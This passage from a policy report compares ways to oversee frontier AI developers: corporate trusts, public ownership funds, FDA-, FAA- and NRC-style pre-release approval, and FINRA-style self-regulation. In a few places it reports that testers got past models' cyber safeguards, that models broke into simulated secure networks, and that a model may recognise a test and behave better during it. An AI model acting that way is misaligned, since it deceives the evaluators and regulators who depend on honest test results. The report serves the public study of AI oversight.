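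The founders can choose to give up their control ten years after the listing, and they lose it automatically if fewer than three of them remain. The trust would then continue until it stepped down with the board's approval or until ordinary shareholders voted to end it, which 凤凰网, citing the later filing, says would take 85% of them. Holders of slightly more than 15% of the votes could therefore keep the trust in place.

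Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, regards the investors' power to end the trust as the best feature of Anthropic's design. In a paper with Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate, he warns that the guardians of a company's mission may harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what they intended. They call this the "Ben & Jerry's risk", after a dispute at the ice-cream company. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reports his reasoning that trustees who know investors can dismiss them will push the company only so far, and will back off if investors strongly object. But an 85% vote is very difficult to organise in a listed company with many small shareholders, some of whom never vote, so trustees have little to fear from it unless they upset almost everyone.

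The public has no comparable power. Anthropic described the trust in 2023 as a purpose trust, which serves a stated purpose rather than named people. It said the company could enforce the trust in court, as could groups of stockholders who had held enough shares for long enough. Similarly, under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over the duty to balance profit with public benefit, and in a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The trust is meant to benefit humanity, but a nurse whose hospital lost its records in an AI-assisted attack could not sue as a member of the public over the trustees' choice of careless directors.

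### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began as a non-profit and later created a commercial subsidiary to raise money. In October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation controlled by the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation owns 26% of the company and can appoint and remove all of its directors, whereas Anthropic's trust has no financial stake and chooses four of seven directors.

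State attorneys general enforce charity law on the public's behalf. Those of Delaware and California could have opposed the restructuring in court, but agreed not to, on conditions. Stokel-Walker describes the agreement with California, under which the Foundation keeps its power over the board. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, also obtained a commitment that directors would consider only the company's mission, not investors' returns, when making safety and security decisions. OpenAI must give her advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

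These conditions are more specific than anything in Anthropic's arrangement, and a public official can enforce them. In daily practice, though, OpenAI decides whether each model is safe enough to release. An internal group assesses the model's risks and recommends safeguards, then the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the decision, which stands unless the committee intervenes.

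Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so the people who might need to overrule the company are largely the people who run it. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard for such directors "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI's exceptions include Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and serves only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

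Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and a donor to it, sued to enforce its charitable purpose, arguing that its leaders had betrayed that purpose for private gain. A federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026. The attorneys general remain the outsiders with the clearest power to hold the Foundation to its terms, and they can also relax those terms. Fried told Gioino that he would not be surprised if OpenAI went back to them for changes if its structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price.

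### Two attempts to overrule a company

OpenAI's earlier non-profit board had full legal control when it dismissed Altman in November 2023. Nearly all of the company's 770 or so employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Fried concludes that the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted. The episode is an imperfect test of safety oversight, because an independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety, had caused the dismissal. But the staff would have had the same power in a dispute about a dangerous model, because a board cannot make employees stay after it dismisses a chief executive.

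Anthropic has given its employees a formal vote in one kind of dispute. This may make an open revolt less likely, but it also gives staff, many of whom own shares, a say over a trust that is meant to be free of financial interest.

Fried and Reiter's other example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that the company would not renew its Israeli licence. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and seven American states sold nearly $1 billion of pension fund holdings. Unilever overrode the directors in 2022 and gave the licensee permanent rights, which they had tried to prevent. Gioino reports that Unilever lost between $20 billion and $26 billion of market value in the months after the 2021 announcement. The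 dispute cannot explain all of that loss, since investors also disliked Unilever's attempt to buy GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business in January 2022.

Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have ever had guardians of this kind, and two of the arrangements went wrong. The count would be higher if it included Danish companies that charitable foundations control. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about a quarter of the shares and three-quarters of the votes in the drug maker Novo Nordisk. In October 2025 it forced out the chairman and several other directors after a disagreement over how fast to change the board, and the company kept operating. This suggests that guardians can use their power without destroying the company, at least when they own a large stake and the staff do not rebel. The dispute was about business, so it does not show that a foundation can make a company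 give up profit for safety.

### Putting a whole firm under a purpose trust

Supporters of purpose trusts would extend Anthropic's idea and give a trust all of a developer's voting shares, so that neither founders nor investors could outvote it. The owners of the clothing company Patagonia set up such a trust in 2022 to protect the company's values, and gave it all the voting stock, about 2% of all shares. A separate non-profit received the other shares and collects the profits.

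Applied to an AI developer, this structure would remove two weaknesses of the present arrangements. The trustees would elect the whole board, which Anthropic's trustees do not, and they would not also be directors of the business, as most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors are. Investors could still hold non-voting shares with a claim on profits.

A purpose trust is harder to enforce than an ordinary trust because it has no beneficiaries who can sue. Many American states let the founding document name an enforcer, a person with the right to take the trustees to court, and let a judge appoint one if the document does not. The choice of enforcer matters almost as much as the choice of trustees. If the company's founders appoint both, the company is close to supervising itself. An attorney general or a public ombudsman would be more independent, though either could bring political pressure.

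A trust's purpose also needs to be definite enough for a court to apply. A judge would struggle to decide whether trustees had benefited humanity, but can tell whether they obeyed an instruction to keep a model offline until an outside laboratory had tested it.

### What 10%, 26% or 50% of the votes can do

Proposals for public ownership usually give the size of the stake, but it is hard to tell from size alone how much control the stake would provide. Suppose a company has 100 shares with one vote each, and every shareholder votes. Shareholders elect directors and approve mergers by a simple majority, but the charter requires 75 votes for a few major changes, such as moving abroad.

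| Votes held | Electing directors | Decisions that need a majority | Decisions that need 75 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Needs at least 41 votes from others | Cannot block alone | Cannot block alone |
| 26 | Needs at least 25 votes from others | Cannot block alone | Can block |
| 50 | Can deadlock an election, but needs one more vote to win | Can block but not pass | Can block |
| 51 | Can elect the whole board | Can pass or block | Can block but not pass |

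The holder of 26 votes gains a veto only because this charter has a 75-vote rule. British company law requires three-quarters of the votes cast to change a company's constitution, so a holder of 26 votes could also block such a change there. Delaware law generally requires a simple majority unless the company sets a higher threshold. In practice, the holder has more power than the table shows because many small shareholders do not vote, and 26 votes are a majority if only 50 are cast.

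None of these shareholders can stop a model's release. Shareholders do not vote on products, so even the holder of 51 votes would have to elect directors willing to intervene.

Real AI companies differ from the example because they separate voting power from financial ownership. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the shares but can replace the whole board because it has special appointment rights. Anthropic's Class A shares together have 49.9% of the general vote, so a fund that bought 10% of them would have about 5%. A fund that bought half of them would have about 25%, and would still lose every general vote in which the founders voted their share against it. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, according to Zinner, but their Class N shares generally have no vote.

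### A public fund with half the industry

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to create an AI sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. AI companies would pay a one-time tax of 50% in stock, which Sanders valued at about $7 trillion. That implies the companies are worth about $14 trillion together. Reuters put Anthropic's expected value at $1.5 trillion in October, so a fund of that size would have to hold shares in many companies besides the specialist AI laboratories.

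How much the public would own depends on how a company paid the tax. If a company with 100 shares issued 50 new ones to the fund, the fund would own 50 of 150 shares, or a third. The company would have to issue 100 new shares to give the fund half. The class of share matters even more. Half of Anthropic in Class N stock would give the public a very valuable stake but no say in the company. Even if the fund held half in Class A stock, the founders would stay in charge unless the law also cancelled their special share.

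Others besides Sanders have proposed or considered public ownership of part of the industry. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman proposed an American Equity Fund. Large companies would pay 2.5% of their market value into it each year in shares, and adult citizens would receive annual payments of money and stock. In 2025 Anthropic included national funds with stakes in AI in a list of policies worth studying. It has since set aside about 5% of its shares, in non-voting Class N stock, for a Public Benefit Fund that can give to charities or otherwise support its mission.

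The Trump administration has gone further through executive action than through legislation. Trump ordered officials to plan a national sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, and that August the government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, worth billions of dollars. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. The government gained more control from the single "golden share" in US Steel it obtained in June 2025, which came with a veto over steps such as moving the headquarters.

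A survey found 69% support for a public fund. That is high for a new idea, but people may like the prospect of a yearly payment without wanting officials to use the fund's shares to choose an AI company's directors.

Norway shows one way to separate a large public fund from politics. Its central bank manages the country's oil fund under rules from the finance ministry, and the fund may generally hold no more than 10% of the votes in any listed company. The fund announces its votes five days before a shareholders' meeting. This arrangement protects companies from sudden political demands, but only because the fund does not try to control them. An American fund with half the votes in an AI developer could not be such a passive investor. Even a policy of never voting would have consequences, because the other shareholders would then make the decisions.

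### Whether ownership gives oversight

The main argument for public ownership as a form of oversight is that an owner can act inside the company before harm occurs, without having to prove that anyone broke a rule. A public majority owner could appoint directors who would delay a model in response to a warning. A government without a licensing law has no obvious substitute for this power.

Owning shares without votes has given shareholders much less power. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, but after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, a government order took the model offline, and shareholders did not vote on it.

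Critics of a public fund worry most about the conflict between owning and regulating. If the government held $7 trillion of AI stock and a pause in new releases reduced its value by a tenth, the fund would lose $700 billion on paper. Ministers who had promised the returns to voters would have a strong reason to avoid the pause. Evidence from other industries suggests that regulators are lenient towards public owners. The political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro found in *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016) that publicly owned American power plants and water utilities were more likely than private ones to break environmental rules, and less likely to be punished for it. Many of those owners were cities answering to regulators at a different level of government, whereas a federal fund would be closer to its AI regulator because both would be federal.

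Supporters can reply that governments already profit from AI through taxes and still regulate the companies that pay those taxes. Governments can also separate the fund from the regulator by giving the fund an independent board and the regulator no share of its returns. This would help with individual decisions, but it would not stop a legislature that depended on the fund's income from weakening the regulator's powers.

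A fund that owned shares across the whole economy would have a better reason to support restraint. If one developer's model enabled attacks on banks and hospitals, the fund would lose money on its other holdings, which the developer's shareholders could ignore. A fund that held only AI companies would have less reason to support restraint, because it would gain from rules that prevented a disaster but lose from any rule that slowed all of those companies down.

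Trustees and public funds also depend on the company for information. Directors see the papers that managers give them, and the trustees who chose those directors may see less. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that outsiders can hardly judge how well a company is governed because companies have to publish so little. Anthropic must warn its trustees of certain transactions, which is useful but does not let them test a model themselves. The obvious remedy is to give trustees their own technical staff and a right to bring in outside evaluators. They would then have some of a regulatory agency's tools, though they could legally compel evidence only from the company they control.

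The third objection is that taking half of a company's stock would deter investors in AI research. Zinner puts Anthropic's long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, at roughly $900 billion, far more than the $117 billion or so the company expected to keep from its share sales. Investors will demand better terms or go elsewhere if they expect the state to take half of what they finance. Defenders of a one-time tax answer that it falls on value that already exists, so it cannot discourage past work. That argument holds only if investors believe the tax will never be repeated, and a legislature cannot bind its successors to that promise.

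Anthropic's listing suggests that investors mind losing money much more than losing control. They bought about $81 billion of its shares in the public offering although the company had warned them that they would generally be unable to affect any shareholder vote, and the shares rose above their offer price. A government that mainly wants oversight therefore has a cheaper option than taking half the stock. It could require each large developer to issue one share with no claim on profits and with specified powers, such as electing two directors or delaying a release for 30 days. An independent public trustee would hold the share and would have no dividends to protect. Investors would still worry, reasonably, about how a future president might use the share, given how the US government acted in June 2026. The share's powers would need to be narrow, and the trustee would need protection from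 being dismissed at will by the president.

### Wide private shareholding

The philosopher Nick Bostrom prefers to leave AI companies in private hands and make it easy for people everywhere to invest in them. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he compares this approach with a state-run project like the Manhattan Project and with an international laboratory. His model would rely on ordinary companies, existing corporate law and supervision by each company's home government. People and governments abroad could buy shares, which would give them part of the gains and perhaps less reason to sabotage the leading developer or race against it.

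The model has the advantage of being close to what already exists. It avoids expropriation, and it leaves the regulating government with a smaller financial interest than Sanders's fund would. It also helps people outside the United States, whom an American fund would probably leave out.

But people with savings can buy many more shares than people without them. A farm worker in Malawi with nothing to invest would gain little from the right to buy shares, unless someone gave her some or her government bought them for her. Foreign shareholders would also depend on the host country to respect their property when AI became most valuable and the temptation to seize their shares was greatest.

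Anthropic has already tried part of the idea by listing its shares. Members of the public can own part of a leading developer, but the founders and the trust still choose its directors. Wide shareholding like this spreads the profits but leaves oversight to the government and whoever holds the special shares. Bostrom accepts a large role for government in his proposal, so it would still need a regulator able to assess an AI model and stop its release.

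## Agencies that approve models before release

Pre-release approval means a developer may not release a model until an overseer has cleared it. American companies already need this kind of permission to sell a new medicine, deliver a new type of airliner or run a nuclear reactor. The three agencies that grant it examine different things at different stages, so an AI regulator would work quite differently depending on which one it copied.

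### Medicines and the burden of proof

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid drug for strep throat after testing only its flavour, appearance and smell. The medicine contained a poison found in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. *Certified Safe* (2024), an early and detailed plan for approving AI models, recalls the disaster because of the law that followed. From 1938, drug makers had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe before they could sell it.

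A drug maker now has to test in stages. After laboratory studies, it asks the FDA for permission to give the drug to people. The first trials look for dangerous effects in a few dozen volunteers, the next look for signs of benefit in up to a few hundred patients, and the largest compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in up to several thousand. FDA reviewers then spend six to ten months on the results, and monitoring continues after approval. The FDA also approves test plans before testing begins and demands more evidence for riskier and more novel products, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023).

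Under such a system, an AI developer would release a model to a few testers, then to several hundred vetted users, and finally to everyone, submitting its results at each step. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 in June somewhat resembled this. The bigger change would be to put the burden of proof on the developer. Under a rule like the FDA's, Anthropic would have had to show that Fable 5 was safe enough before releasing it in June, and any gap in its evidence would have counted against release.

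A weakness of the 1938 law was that a company could sell a new drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days. When a company applied in 1960 to sell the sedative thalidomide, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time, until doctors in Europe linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress gave the FDA 180 days, required proof that drugs work, and barred companies from selling a new drug without the FDA's explicit approval. OpenAI has proposed something close to the 1938 rule for AI models.

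### Aircraft and the manufacturer's own inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design of an aircraft. Early in a project, the agency and the manufacturer agree on a "certification basis", a list of everything the design must do, and the manufacturer plans a test or an analysis for each item. The items are specific. For example, a twin-engined airliner at 400 feet after take-off must still be able to climb at a gradient of 1.2%, and its emergency lights must last at least ten minutes after a crash landing. Unusual features need extra requirements, of which the Airbus A380 had 32.

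An AI agency that followed this pattern would write a similar list for each model. It might require, for example, that paid testers who try for a month fail to get usable instructions for a biological weapon. The developer would know in advance what it had to show, and the agency would find it harder to refuse a model just because an official disliked the company.

But the FAA leaves some of these checks to the manufacturer's own employees, whom it authorises to confirm on its behalf that the design meets the requirements. This went badly wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing added software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots, let it rely on a single sensor, and made it more powerful late in development. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had misled the FAA officials who decided what airline pilots had to learn about the software. Two of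 the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people.

*Certified Safe* bases its scheme mainly on the FAA, which it praises because American commercial aviation had suffered only two deaths since 2010. That figure left out the 737 MAX crashes, which happened abroad. It is also out of date, because a collision over Washington killed 67 people in January 2025. Flying is still very safe, but the FAA's record is not a reason to copy its system of delegation.

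AI developers know more about their models than officials do, as Boeing did about its aircraft, so an AI agency would face the same pressure to delegate. But it would have far less to check. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology on OpenAI's proposal, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers and argues that the government could assess so few itself, perhaps faster than it could build and certify an industry of private assessors. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation would let government-approved private assessors take over gradually, as long as the government kept the power to act when they failed. Neither plan would let a developer's own staff sign the certificate. Congress kept delegation after the 737 MAX crashes, but in 2020 it gave the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees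 who do the work and required manufacturers to disclose systems like the one on that aircraft. An AI law would need a similar rule about late changes, so that a developer could not test one version of a model and release a stronger one.

### Reactors and permission to build

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) steps in earliest. A company needs its permission both to build a reactor and to operate one, and NRC inspectors then work at each plant. Companies used to apply for the two permissions separately, so they could spend heavily on a plant and never be able to run it. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and never went into commercial service, because local officials refused to take part in evacuation plans and the NRC granted the full operating licence only after the owner had agreed to close the plant. Since 1989 companies have been able to apply for a combined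 licence. The equivalent for AI would be permission to train a model, granted before anyone knew exactly what the model would be able to do.

Requiring permission this early would cover dangers that a rule about release misses. A reactor can melt down before it sells any electricity. Similarly, thieves can steal a model that nobody outside the company has used, and the company's own staff may give it access to important systems months before launch. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, said in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company's Astra model had to pass an alignment evaluation before wider internal use. This evaluation looks for signs that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. He also called for a law requiring developers to warn any organisation whose protected systems a model had broken into during development or testing.

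The argument against licensing training is that officials would have to judge a forecast and could stop research that would have turned out to be harmless. An agency could instead allow training without a license and require tests before a company's staff use a powerful new model widely. These tests would catch many of the internal dangers, but not theft during training.

Critics also blame the NRC for making nuclear power slow and expensive, and expect an AI regulator to do the same to AI. In the most recent large project, Southern Company applied in 2008 to build two reactors at its Vogtle site in Georgia, received its licence in 2012 and began running the first reactor commercially in 2023. Construction problems, including the bankruptcy of the reactors' designer, caused most of the delay after 2012, so the project only partly supports the critics. Still, a four-year review would be far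 too long for an AI model. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so even a six-month review like the FDA's would last longer than a model stays at the frontier.

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that holding back a frontier model could do more harm than holding back a treatment for a disease, because the model might speed up progress across the whole economy. This objection would be serious for a year-long review but is much weaker for a month-long one, because the public can keep using the previous model and loses only the improvement. Reviewers can also do much of their work during training, as *Certified Safe* proposes. People with urgent needs do not have to wait either. In August, days after delaying Astra, OpenAI gave vetted cyber defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted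 new model* (2026).

### One model's path through a review

Under *Certified Safe*, a new model would pass through five phases, and its developer would need the agency's agreement to move from each phase to the next.

The developer first reports how much computing power it will use for training. If the total is above 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, Heron enters the approval process. Otherwise, the agency normally takes no further action. Computing power is easy to estimate in advance and roughly tracks what a model can do, but the relationship changes as methods improve. *Certified Safe* itself notes that a small model from late 2023 outperformed the best model of 2021, which had forty times as many parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The threshold will therefore miss a growing number of dangerous models each year unless the agency can lower it or add a test of ability.

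Next, the developer applies for permission to train. It describes Heron's design and data, the security of its data centres, and what it expects the model to be able to do at several points during training. It might predict, for example, that Heron will find simple software flaws by the halfway point but will not be able to break into a well-defended network. A board of officials and independent experts checks the reasoning. The developer has reason to forecast honestly, because an exaggerated forecast would bring expensive security requirements and a low one could lead to a pause later.

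Training takes several months, during which the developer tests saved copies of the model, Heron. If a copy breaks into a well-defended network halfway through, the developer must revise its forecast and strengthen its security, and the board may halt training. Meanwhile, the agency writes the certification basis, and the developer plans an experiment for each requirement in it.

After training, the developer runs the experiments and the agency verifies them, since a company might leave out results it dislikes. Heron passes the biological tests, but testers get past its cyber safeguards. The board can refuse approval until the developer fixes the problem, or approve Heron for a narrower use, such as work by vetted security companies. A "deployment card" sets out the conditions.

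Monitoring continues after release, because millions of users will try things that a few hundred testers did not. If a user finds a reliable way round the safeguards, the agency can order a recall. For a model that runs on the developer's own servers, this means switching it off or restricting it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June. If the developer has published the model's weights, the files needed to run it, nobody can recall all the copies. The agency can stop an open model only before release, so it would have good reason to test such models more thoroughly.

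*Certified Safe* admits that a dishonest developer could evade much of this. It could secretly use Heron internally, falsify an experiment, or release a different model from the one it had tested. The plan's main safeguards against this are inspections and legal protection for employees who report wrongdoing.

### What the tests can show

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of FDA drug regulation, examined the analogy with medicines in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), a paper with Carson Ezell. They argue that it fits badly in several ways: the product is hard to define, nobody can list the possible harms or estimate their odds, the harm may spread well beyond the user, and many companies contribute to the finished service. They do not rule out approval, and they expect better tests and experience with lighter rules to make it more workable.

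Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show how hard it is to define the product. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a decision about one would not have settled whether the other was safe. A pill, by contrast, has the same ingredients for everyone who takes it. The agency could approve a model together with its safeguards and intended users, and require a new review when any of these changes. The AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation* suggests applying FDA methods mainly to particular uses of AI, where testers can define "safe" and "effective". This would work for a program that reads X-rays, but it would do little about an intruder who uses a general-purpose chatbot to attack a hospital, because nobody would submit that use for approval.

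The uncertainty about harms is harder to deal with, because an approval system needs tests that separate safe models from dangerous ones. Two assessments of GPT-6 Astra show how much the results can depend on the test. The security company Irregular gave the model tasks that involved finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the hard tasks, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top "Elite" category. The British government's AI Security Institute built a simulated network with strong security and no deliberate way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both broke into it without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

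These results are compatible, since the tasks were different. But an agency that had seen only Irregular's Elite score might have concluded that the model could not defeat the best defences. A success proves that a model can do something, but a model that can do it may still fail if the testers choose the wrong task, give it poor tools or stop too soon. Agencies rely heavily on failures when deciding whether to approve a model, because they want to know what it cannot do.

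Testing the safeguards avoids part of this problem but creates another, because safeguards that block most attacks can still fail against someone who keeps trying. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, SecurityWeek reported. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who made twenty would get through at least once about 83% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer can ban an account after the third. Even so, this is far less strict than the standard in aviation, where the FAA expects a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

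A supporter of approval can answer that medicine once had the same problem. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. AI developers might invest much more in testing if they could not sell a model without the results. This is the most persuasive reply to the measurement objection, but a model, unlike a drug, may recognise a test and behave better during it.

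An agency also has to decide what to do in the years before the tests improve. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles and close supervision, then adding detailed rules as understanding grows. It argues that detailed rules written too early go out of date and encourage box-ticking. For Heron, the first certification basis might require the developer to convince the board that the model would not give much help to someone planning a biological attack. A later one could name the test and the required score. Principles leave an agency more discretion than detailed rules do, so an agency that worked from them would need to give detailed written reasons for its decisions.

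### Anthropic's proposal

In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if made badly. He had previously favoured laws that only required companies to disclose their tests and incidents. He now wanted an agency like the FAA, with outside tests of every model above a threshold and the government able to block or reverse a release. He added that stricter measures might soon be necessary if the most powerful systems came to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft.

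Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed framework with the essay. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Each developer would publish its results when it released a significantly more capable model, and a general risk report at least every six months. It would also give an independent evaluator the uncensored report and access to its most capable models, and the evaluator would publish its own opinion.

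Under the main option for enforcement, an agency could act on any of four grounds:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe from the model as released, even with its safeguards working.

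The agency could then seek fines, stop the developer from releasing further models until it corrected the fault, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

The framework's agency would be less like the FAA than Amodei's essay suggests. The FAA must certify a new type of aircraft before an airline can carry passengers on it, but the framework does not make a developer wait for clearance before each release. The agency would have something closer to a power of recall, plus a power to hold up the next model. One optional safeguard would narrow its role further by forbidding it to act on its own view of the risk. If government scientists thought a model was dangerous and the evaluator did not, the agency could act only if it found fault with the evaluator or the paperwork.

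Anthropic included limits like this because it feared arbitrary decisions. The agency might also have to ask a court for each remedy. Even the libertarian Cato Institute, which opposes heavy regulation, argues that a vetting system established by Congress would have to give public reasons and allow appeals, which the White House's improvised approach in June did not.

Others suspected a commercial motive. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* points out that large companies can afford lawyers and delays, while start-ups, universities and open-source developers often cannot. The framework's financial test addresses most of this worry. It would exempt a university laboratory with a $50 million budget, however much computing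 power it used, and a new company with modest sales. Khan worries that audits and tests could act as a "tollbooth" when a growing company enters the regulated group. The government could reduce that cost by paying for a company's first review.

Every exemption for small developers leaves a gap in safety. A start-up that spent $200 million copying a leading laboratory's methods could train a model capable of serious cyberattacks and have no obligations to the agency. Anthropic acknowledges that the computing power needed for a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on a model's abilities may make sense later. That would close the gap but bring back the entry barrier for small companies whose models turned out to be powerful.

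### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require the most capable models to be evaluated by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, before public release, once the unit had enough staff and expertise. CAISI would assess the model and its safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not approve or block the release. The developer would make that decision, then publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its legal deadline for any reason, the developer could release the model without penalty.

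Neither OpenAI's plan nor Anthropic's framework fully amounts to pre-release approval. OpenAI's plan requires developers to wait for a test but lets them ignore the result. Anthropic's framework allows an agency to stop a dangerous model, but developers don't have to wait before releasing one.

Khan notes that the deadline makes the rule least effective when CAISI has the most models to test. If three companies submitted models in the same month, the last model in the queue might go on sale untested. She suggests replacing automatic permission with a limited extension. With a 30-day deadline, for example, CAISI might be able to take another 15 days if it explained in writing what it still had to test. This would prevent open-ended delays without letting an agency's silence count as approval, as it once did at the FDA.

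OpenAI reasonably argues that officials should not make the final decision, because an agency that can forbid a release can also use that power to punish a company or influence what its chatbot says. Publicity also has some force, since a developer that ignored a public warning and then caused a disaster would face lawsuits and angry customers. The blueprint would also bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not gone through a recognised evaluation, which gives developers a reason to cooperate even if CAISI is late. Khan accepts that this combination is workable for most risks, but she objects to relying on it for the worst ones, because paying damages after a biological attack does not undo the harm.

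Legislators have so far been closer to OpenAI's position. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. The comparison ends in June 2026, before the largest jump in the models' cyber abilities. By September, Lehane was calling for common standards on when development should slow or stop, but he did not say the government should be able to block a release.

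### What an agency would do about GPT-6.2 Astra

The British test gives these proposals a concrete case. Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that the model broke into the institute's hardest network in all 12 runs. The testers had switched off its cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the model can do, not what an ordinary customer can get it to do. The result is also a good guide to what a thief could do with a stolen copy, because someone with the weights can remove the safeguards.

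Under *Certified Safe*, the agency would ideally have learned this during training and immediately demanded stronger security. It would then have kept the model off the market until the developer showed, in tests with the safeguards on, that outsiders could not easily get the same help. Meanwhile, it could have approved a version for vetted defenders. If the result had come only after release, as it did in Britain, the agency could have ordered the developer to restrict or withdraw the model while it ran those tests.

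Under Anthropic's framework, the British result would not be enough for the agency to act, because the fourth ground concerns the model as released, with safeguards working. An independent evaluator would first have to test the safeguards and the company's security, and conclude that a significant risk of catastrophe remained. The agency could then go to court, if the law required it, or restrict the model directly. This requirement protects a developer from losing its product because of an alarming headline, but meeting it could take weeks while the model was in use. For imminent dangers, Anthropic suggests temporary orders that would lapse unless a court upheld them.

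Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would have run its own evaluation before release and recommended stronger safeguards. OpenAI would have decided whether to add them and told the public what it had done. If CAISI had still been testing when the deadline passed, the model could have gone on sale anyway.

OpenAI held back an earlier Astra model without any such law. Its "Critical" category covers models that can, among other things, carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general instruction. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. It delayed the release and strengthened the safeguards, which supports its view that developers can respond responsibly to a bad result. But OpenAI had written the threshold, run the tests and judged the improvements itself, and under its blueprint a developer that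 reached a different judgment could still release the model.

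## Industry-funded bodies under government supervision

In that case OpenAI judged its own model, whereas under an approval law a government agency would have done so. A self-regulatory organisation is a private body that would do the job under a public agency's supervision. Two proposals for one are modelled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published the first in July 2026, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the other.

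### How FINRA works

A firm that wants to trade securities for the American public generally has to join FINRA. More than 3,200 firms belong, according to the Washington Examiner, and they fund the organisation, which gets no tax money. FINRA writes rules for brokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) generally has to approve these rules, and can also change or delete them. Thomas (2026) explains in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that approved rules bind members with the force of law.

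FINRA's examiners check whether firms obey the rules. If they find that a broker has been trading constantly in a customer's account to earn commissions, FINRA can investigate, hold a hearing, and fine the broker or bar him from the industry. He can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA can also expel a firm, which usually ends its business.

FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Public governors cannot have significant business ties to a member firm. The industry would win any vote in which two public governors sided with it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes a worry about "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest and the board gradually loses sight of the public's priorities.

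The government's control over brokers' self-regulation was once much looser. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, wanted the stock exchanges to lead while the government kept a loaded shotgun "behind the door". Self-regulation fell short, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power over private bodies' rules and disciplinary decisions, according to the Cato Institute (2026).

### Hassabis's proposal

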